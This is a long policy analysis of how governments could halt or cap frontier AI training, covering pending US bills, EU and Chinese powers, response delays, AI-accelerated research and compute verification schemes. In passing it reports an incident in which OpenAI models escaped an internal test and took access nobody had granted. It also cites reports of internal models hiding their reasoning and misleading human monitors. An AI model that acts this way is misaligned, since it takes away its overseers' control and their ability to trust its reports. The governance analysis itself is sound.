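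The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident could involve a weapon, a crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The Act treats such a risk as "imminent" if it is present or impending. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could still be some way off. The definition is therefore more useful against loss of control than the word "imminent" suggests.

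The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, before anyone had completed a technical assessment. He wouldn't have to warn the company first if the danger was too urgent. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges until he issued a final order. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to defend his evidence and decide within 30 days of the request.

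A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. Keeping one model on hold for a year would take at least four written findings, and the company could challenge any of them in court. If a new Secretary did not renew the order, it would expire and the company could resume. These limits are a sensible protection against abuse, but they make the power poorly suited to a long pause.

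The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would take about a month to pass that threshold. If officials tried to stop a run in its first week, the company could argue that no frontier model existed yet. The Secretary would reply that a power over "development" makes little sense if it begins only after much of the development is over. He would have a stronger case if the new run built on a model he had already suspended, because an order suspending a model also covers later models that learn substantially from its outputs or weights.

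Officials could raise the threshold by regulation, but the bill gives them no power to lower it. As training methods improved, Congress would have to pass another law to keep equally capable models covered.

The bill would also make this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If a president used the Defense Production Act to stop a run on those grounds, the order would be unenforceable. The president could still act for other reasons, such as keeping technology away from China. The exclusivity clause seems designed partly to prevent a repeat of what happened in June, and it would give companies clearer rules. But a government that needed to stop several companies for two years would have fewer existing powers it could adapt. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in a House committee.

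### A kill switch for models already running

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop inference and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after an incident, and an appeal to the department would not suspend the order. The company would have to preserve the model weights so it could switch the system back on later.

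The actions listed in the bill all apply to systems that are already running. The bill also allows any "proportionate" response, which a Secretary might try to stretch to cover training, but the text offers little support for that. To be covered, a company must also make the technology available to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. On a strict reading, this excludes a new model that the company does not make available to others.

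Under the bill, an AI system pursuing goals its developer didn't intend counts as an incident, unless it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face hack began in an internal test, so the definition might not cover it. A government lawyer would argue that the test stopped being a controlled one once the models reached the internet, and OpenAI's lawyer would presumably argue the opposite. The bill should specify whether such cases count.

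### A ban with prison sentences

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to stop dangerous AI development before there is an incident. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process ready. The bill uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100 chips could pass in about a month. Grok 4's training run used about 50 times the threshold.

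MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the penalties include what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve. The new agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

The bill's early summary defined superintelligence as systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that companies could easily modify to do so. By the time the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition had changed to AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or can disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

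The bill's list of "precursor" traits may matter more than either definition. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, identifies six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The article notes that the bill's sponsors have said today's models can automate research, so the bill would outlaw models that companies already use.

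Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do, before they have done harm. That is less persuasive, because a law that applies only after superintelligence causes harm may come too late. The bill's vagueness is a better reason to worry. Companies often discover what a model can do only after training it, and the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An engineer could face prison because a model turned out to be better at AI research than expected. A cautious company might respond by not training large models at all. Some supporters would welcome that, but they should then write that rule directly. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves itself, which he thought some Republicans might support.

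| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | Compute worth more than $100 million | 10^25 FLOP |
| When the government can act | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | After an incident | From the start |
| Power over training | Can suspend one company's development of a model | None listed | Pauses advanced development and bans some systems permanently |
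| Largest penalties | $10 million a day, or 10 years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company |

None of these bills is law. The fines would matter less than the prison terms. A company that ignored one FRONTIER Act order for a year would owe $3.65 billion, at $10 million a day, which is small compared with what the industry spends on data centres.

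In March 2026, Sanders also introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress to limit compute directly by halting new data centres. Building inspectors could enforce the halt, but companies could keep training on the chips they already had.

Amodei's outline of legislation, from the end of November, includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Its effect depends on what a company may do while it waits. If the company cannot use the new model in its own research, the wait would slow its work on the next model, like a short version of the nine-month rule that the AI Futures Project has suggested. If the wait applies only to customers, the company loses some sales but can continue its research. In either case it could use its chips to train something else, so a fixed delay is consistent with Amodei's opposition to a halt.

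### Brussels and Beijing

The European Union already has a compute threshold in law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Sanders bill uses the same threshold, but the EU imposes these duties instead of a pause. Forkast reports that the EU has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies.

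The European Commission can fine a company and restrict its model in the European market or withdraw it. That threat could influence how a large company trains, because it would not want to lose the market. But the EU cannot directly switch off a cluster in Texas, and a company that keeps its best model inside an American laboratory may have little in Europe for the Commission to withdraw.

China's published rules also focus on services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for many public products but exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. In practice, the government has much broader authority. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares. In September 2025, regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips.

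Beijing could probably stop a training run it knew about without first finding a law that authorized it. Chinese officials control permits, financing and much of the electricity supply, and the courts answer to the Communist Party, so a company would have little hope of resisting.

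## Can governments act as fast as AI progresses?

A leader with the power to stop a training run can still act too late. Someone in government first has to notice a change, and officials have to agree on what it means. Then a leader has to decide what to do, and agencies and companies have to carry out the decision.

These stages can take very different amounts of time, as they did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Health Organization learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. President Trump declared a national emergency 73 days later, on 13 March 2020, and much of that time went on arguing about how serious the disease was. Once American politicians agreed, they moved fast. Trump signed a $2.2 trillion relief act on 27 March, eight days after it was introduced in the Senate. Carrying out decisions went less well. Federal officials sent test kits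 to state laboratories in early February, but a flaw kept most of the laboratories from using them until the end of the month.

### What can officials see inside an AI company?

American officials see an unreleased model if its developer chooses to show it. Google put its latest model through the government's voluntary process for pre-release access, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. A model that a company keeps for its own research may never go through that process, because the company isn't preparing to release it.

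Fist and colleagues found that the law requires companies to disclose very little about how far they have automated their own research. They describe a June 2026 bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports on internal models, including any that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially speed up AI research. Wiblin wants Congress to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which models they are training now and how much compute they are using, which anyone considering limits on training would need to know.

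An investigation at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can miss. METR spent 11 weeks there, from August to October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Part of the evidence came from three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise kept its old pace, as the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

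Anthropic used its right to redact METR's report to remove most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a decent reason to keep them from the public, but a much weaker one to keep them from a government that can protect secrets.

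Companies' own assessments are a poor substitute for this kind of access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

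On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to control internal models more powerful than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the companies. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these people described models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the systems had become difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought they could fix the problem.

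The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily judge how bad the failures were. But the companies didn't dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but government testers could lose their main opportunity to examine the models. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports researchers' warnings that even internal testing carries risks, and links unreleased models to the Hugging Face hack. For now, officials depend heavily on voluntary disclosures and leaks to learn about such models, much as they do in *AI 2027*.

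### Agreeing on what the evidence means

Better access would help officials notice a change, but they would still have to interpret it. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's best estimate for October was right at the threshold, but METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

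A regulator would respond very differently to the two ends of that range. METR's investigators probably had better access than any official, and they still disagreed among themselves about parts of the evidence. Their colleague Ajeya Cotra read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. If a law used the same threshold, Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably argue that the company had not crossed it.

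International agreement on the evidence takes longer. The International AI Safety Report, which has the backing of 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025. By October of that year its leaders had added a shorter update because an annual report couldn't keep up, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, explain. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best AI could complete half the time had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours. (Researchers measure the length by how long a human would take.)

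The US government took about two years to go from a warning about an atomic bomb to a large effort to build one. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939 and drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible. An adviser delivered it on 11 October, and a government committee on uranium met ten days later. But the committee began with a grant of $6,000, and the work stayed small because many American scientists doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. In 1941 a British study concluded that it could be done. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October, and the Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, three years after the letter.

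Roosevelt was not the main cause of the delay. He responded to the letter within days and approved the larger effort soon after his advisers became convinced. AI may be harder to agree about, because nobody can calculate when a model becomes uncontrollable, whereas physicists could calculate roughly how much uranium a bomb needed.

### Orders in days, treaties in years

An executive order can be very fast. Lutnick's June order came three days after Anthropic released the models, and the company complied the same day. But the order covered only one company and two finished products. To cap training everywhere, officials would need an inventory of chips, trained inspectors and rules for telling research from ordinary use. Creating an inspectorate would take longer than issuing an order.

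Statutes usually take much longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the law entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. ChatGPT came out during this process, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of AI the original proposal had barely considered. In the United States, House members introduced their first bills within days of learning about the Hugging Face hack, but more than four months later none has become law. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year.

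The pandemic relief law of March 2020 shows that Congress can move quickly. But that law sent money to most of the country, while a training cap would impose immediate losses on some of its richest companies. Their lobbyists would probably fight the cap even during an emergency.

A treaty can take years even when both sides want one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958 and got stuck on inspections, which the Americans wanted in order to detect underground tests. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. The following July, negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in less than two weeks, and it took effect in October 1963, almost five years after the talks began. They finished quickly partly because they let underground tests continue, so they no longer had to agree on inspections.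 Negotiators of a compute treaty couldn't drop inspections so easily, because a training run doesn't produce fallout that other countries can detect.

### What government exercises found

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a meeting in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed how AI might develop by 2030. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. The scenarios ranged from a stall in AI progress to a rogue superintelligence. The group that discussed the rogue superintelligence expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". Another group thought governments would probably try to take over a company's superintelligence once they understood its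 strategic importance.

In the closing session, participants asked for as much early warning as possible, measurable milestones with a response prepared for each, and faster, more iterative policymaking. Earlier, several people in the group on the rogue superintelligence had suggested that simpler AI agents could help monitor an international agreement, which might shorten one of the delays.

After a day on the subject, the workshop's participants, who work in national security, considered their own institutions too slow. The workshop didn't test how quickly officials would respond, since the organisers sent out a background paper with the scenarios beforehand, and the rogue superintelligence was assumed to be able to outthink humanity. The public report came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop.

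Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that measures can suddenly become politically acceptable, as happened during the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They therefore want governments to design emergency measures now, even ones that have no chance of being adopted today.

Exercises help governments prepare only if officials act on the results. From January to August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a flu pandemic starting in China. It showed that agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country would run short of medical supplies. Officials had a draft report by October, but a few months later they faced Covid with many of the same problems.

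### What does a delay cost?

If algorithmic progress is *m* times faster than usual, a delay of *d* days means losing about *d* × *m* days of progress at the usual rate. The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. A delay of that length would mean losing 180 days of ordinary progress if progress were 10 times faster than usual, and 900 days, or about two and a half years, if it were 50 times faster.

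| Delay | Multiplier of 3 | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days (the June restrictions) | 8 weeks | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 73 days (first report of Covid to the US national emergency) | 7 months | 2 years | 10 years |
| 3 years (Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project) | 9 years | 30 years | 150 years |

The last row is unrealistic because the multiplier would not stay constant for three years. If the multiplier rises during a delay, the simple calculation underestimates how much progress AI makes in that time. For example, if it climbs steadily from 10 to 20 over an 18-day delay, AI advances as much as it would in 270 days at the normal pace.

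The calculated figure may also be too high, mainly because of compute. A multiplier of 50 assumes that AI can get around slow experiments and a limited supply of chips. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that shortages of memory chips were holding AI back and that this might be a good thing (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). The multiplier covers only algorithms, so the formula also leaves out any progress from adding chips, which would continue at its usual pace during a government's delay.

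Diminishing returns could keep the multiplier from getting very high. As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further improvement takes more work, so AI has to become a better researcher just to maintain the same pace. Naam estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, AI could still speed up research a good deal without setting off an intelligence explosion. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

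### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. These statements are hard to reconcile. DeepMind may have sped up since the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term for any help from AI. The report is probably the better evidence, but only for the period it covers.

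The evidence of a speed-up is stronger for Anthropic. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Rodriguez reports that neither a hiring spree nor a research breakthrough could explain why the speed-up had lasted so long, though either might have started it.

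Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own doubts. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

METR's figure covers all capabilities, while the progress multiplier covers only algorithms. One of Plan A's authors assumed that algorithms and data normally account for half of AI progress. If so, and if AI caused 80% of a doubling, then AI has raised the pace of the algorithmic half from 0.5 to 1.3, a multiplier of about 2.6. This rough conversion of an uncertain estimate suggests that the table's column for a multiplier of 3 is closest to conditions at Anthropic today. An 18-day delay would then allow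 less than two months of ordinary progress, which most governments could tolerate. A law that takes three years would come too late to be much use.

AI still does much worse when it works alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

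Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the OpenAI data that real research is much messier than benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably finish grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or a projection from METR's benchmark would imply. Hale (2026) writes in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that human review becomes the next bottleneck, because agents produce new code quickly but people then have to check it.

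None of this contradicts METR's finding, because researchers can work much faster with an assistant that would fail on its own, and METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly use AI in this way. The results are evidence against a multiplier of 50 within months. But METR saw no significant bottleneck to continued progress over the next year, although it had little confidence in that conclusion and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

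Experts disagree about what happens after AI can do research by itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about the latest models but also have more incentive to believe in them. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems for internal use. The sample is small, and opinion may have changed because the interviews took place before the speed-up that METR measured.

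### Does slow adoption give governments time?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments have much more time than these forecasts suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is slow. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes can do serious harm will be especially careful with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and would rather governments made society more resilient than restricted who may develop AI.

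This is a good argument about jobs and the economy, where institutions can respond as the effects appear. It is less convincing about AI research, because AI companies adopt their own products exceptionally quickly and can use one model to build the next without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt either. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, 62% more than in September.

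Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a very capable model in a laboratory has little power over the outside world, and that people can decide how much to give it. The Hugging Face hack is a problem for this view because OpenAI's models took access that nobody had given them. The damage was small, so the episode doesn't prove that such a model could seize much power. But slow adoption by customers didn't prevent the hack, and it could reduce the number of public accidents that might prompt a government to act.

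## Can governments find the chips and check what they are used for?

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, they would have to find the chips, check what people do with them, and convince each other that nobody is running a secret project. Two designs for how this might work both come from people who want AI to slow down, so their optimism about enforcement needs checking.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The other design, Plan A's inspection system, would let training continue under a rising ceiling.

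The draft treaty sorts training runs by size:

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

No one could keep more than sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Someone would have to run that much hardware continuously for two years to break the ban. Companies could keep using existing models, but they could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train one further.

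These limits are very strict. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the size of the largest run the treaty allows, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the treaty's limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, as Plan A does, but they limit FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### New chips

New chips are the easiest to control because so few factories can make them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would track each AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through packaging and testing, to its installation in a declared data centre. They could recognise AI chips by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, so factories could keep making phone chips much as before. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Plan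 A would also put auditors from both countries in the factories.

The most important factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. As a precedent for inspections there, Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States, even though Taiwan is outside the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. China's chip factories would probably be harder to inspect, because American inspectors would have to work inside an industry that the US government has spent years trying to hold back.

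### Chips already sold

Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of useful compute is in large data centres, so inspectors could ignore laptops and start-ups with a few servers.

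Outsiders can already find much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that its public database of large data centres covered 46% of it on 3 December 2026, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%. Satellite images are especially useful because companies' announcements are unreliable. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compared official construction timelines and permits with what was visible on the ground and found that they did not always match.

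Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At that size, police would have to do most of the searching, using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Police searches work much better if the government directing them wants to find the chips.

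Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips could go missing. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers get around them through front companies and dealers in other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3% of the world's.

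In the largest alleged case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate is about how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

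Other estimates are lower but compatible. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS (2025)). A ChinaTalk analyst estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The agreement between the three isn't strong confirmation, because the two later ones both draw on the first.

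If smugglers have moved 3% of the world's compute, that is twice as much as Plan A expects to remain hidden. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Chinese company using a smuggled chip knows where it is, and Beijing could order the company to declare it. But Plan A is supposed to work even if China cheats as much as it can, and a cheating government would already have hundreds of thousands of chips that no honest sales record links to China. So finding 98.5% of compute looks achievable if both governments help with the search, but optimistic if one of them is hiding chips.

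### Moving the chips to monitored sites

The draft treaty gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, put it in a declared facility, and hand over a register with locations and serial numbers. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Once chips were registered, a country would need permission to move them, and broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

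Four months is fast for such a large job, and some countries might have to build new facilities first. Scher and colleagues suggest the deadlines could depend on a site's size, with ten days for sites above 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those above 10,000. That would put most of the compute under inspection quickly but give anyone with a small cluster more time to hide it.

### Telling training from inference

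Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to check what they are doing. This is easiest when the chips are switched off, and the draft treaty requires that wherever inspectors have no other way to be sure. The next easiest method is for inspectors to replace the fast connections between groups of servers with slow ones. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model. Running a trained model doesn't require this, so a site with slow connections could still run models but would struggle to train a large one.

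This works for the methods of 2025, but the line between training and inference is getting less clear. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve models, a company uses much of its compute to have the model attempt tasks, which looks like inference. A company could also use inference for forbidden research by asking a permitted model to design the next one. Scher and colleagues considered this a minor problem in August 2025 because models then weren't good enough researchers. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the problem is no longer minor.

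A more ambitious method would record what the chips do. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that works roughly as follows:

1. A device called a network tap copies the data passing between servers.
2. The data centre's operator keeps the copy, which contains business secrets and customers' messages. Inspectors get only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if the operator altered the record.
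3. Later, inspectors choose some records at random. The operator loads them into a sealed computer, which repeats the declared work and compares the results.
4. The sealed computer gives inspectors an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the work was inference on an approved model.

If 1% of the records conceal forbidden work, 300 random checks will miss all of it only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). That assumes the taps capture everything, so people also have to guard the building and look for cables that bypass the taps. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* adds that neither country would have to trust a chip made by the other. Each could repeat the calculations on its own hardware, and they would share only simple analogue components that both can inspect.

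Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unsolved engineering problems, such as whether a fibre-optic signal stays strong enough after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough taps that can handle the traffic. Cankaya wants to start by showing that an existing data centre can be refitted to run models but not train them.

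| Tool | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where the largest sites are | In use |
| Sales records and customer checks | Who bought the chips | In use, but smugglers get round them |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether the chips are present and switched on | Routine in nuclear plants, and could move to data centres |
| Slow cables between servers | That a site can't train large models | Needs a demonstration |
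| Chips that report what they are running | Which software is in use | Early versions, which a chip's owner could probably defeat |
| Network taps with repeated calculations | What the chips did | Design, with parts still to develop |
| Off switches controlled by a rival country | Nothing, but they can stop the chips | Proposal |

Plan A estimates that its monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. The first installations would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would raise the price of each new data centre by 0.1% to 1%. At the 2026 spending level of $700 billion, monitoring would cost $0.7 billion to $7 billion a year, which the industry could easily afford.

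The schedule is less certain than the cost. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could check rules on data centres within a few years if they seriously tried to build and install the hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for secure monitoring built into the chips, and they had seen little progress in the year after that estimate was published. It therefore seems possible to have the hardware ready in one to two years, but only if work starts now and few things go wrong. If a treaty were signed before the hardware was ready, governments would have to rely on inspectors, slow network cables and switching chips off.

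Occasional visits wouldn't be enough. Kokotajlo points out that if auditors came once a month, a company could do what it liked between visits. It might also disguise dangerous training as safety research, and a government auditor might not have the expertise to notice. The draft treaty therefore requires continuous monitoring, while Plan A relies partly on its requirement that research be public. As a first step, Kokotajlo would have the United States require AI companies to use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research and training. Inspectors could check this rough split without understanding every experiment.

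### Could the hidden 1.5% become dangerous?

Plan A calculates that a covert project using all of the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese government smuggles chips into a secret site beneath a hydroelectric dam. The project makes progress, but it has so little compute that the open projects stay ahead.

The missing share is a small percentage but a large amount of compute. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, then 1.5% was about 330,000. Chips with that much computing power could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six weeks and pass the draft treaty's 10^24 limit in about two hours. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027, and 1.5% of that would be 1.5 million. A covert project of this size could train large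 models, but whether it could build superintelligence in a few years depends on how much compute the research needs.

Two estimates from the debate over Plan A can be combined to calculate roughly how slow a covert project would be. If the project had a thirtieth of the compute that a leading laboratory had before the deal, and ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, an intelligence explosion at the project would be about 11 times slower than at the laboratory.

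| Length of the explosion at a leading laboratory | Length in the covert project |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 years |
| 4 months | Less than 4 years |
| 1 month | 11 months |

The first row matches Plan A's estimate well. In the second row, the covert project would finish in the deal's early years. So a decade is a reasonable estimate if an intelligence explosion is fairly slow, but it isn't a safe minimum.

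Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's laboratories to do it in a few months, and should be even more worried about having no deal. That is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal would be safe, because a fast intelligence explosion would make both dangerous.

Published research and stolen model weights would help a covert project, but its chips would wear out. A critic in a discussion with the AI Futures Project believes that most chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a ten-year project would need replacements from factories where inspectors are present. The critic also thinks there is a more than 70% chance that spies would discover such a project. That number is a guess, but hundreds of engineers and a large power supply would plausibly be hard to keep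 secret for ten years.

The same critic would go much further and destroy the chip factories, the machines that equip them and many of the existing chips. If the deal then collapsed, rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would be worth far more once everyone else had given theirs up. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying chips, but decided that inspection was good enough to let the world keep using AI. They conceded that a country with chips could break out of the treaty much sooner than one that had to build factories first.

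### Checking research is harder than counting chips

A fixed limit on compute restricts AI development less as training methods improve, so the draft treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would cover work on training across many scattered sites, because such training could make small unmonitored clusters dangerous. The largest run of that kind so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. But 0.1% of Grok 4's training run is 5×10^23 FLOP, which is half the size at which the treaty would ban a run.

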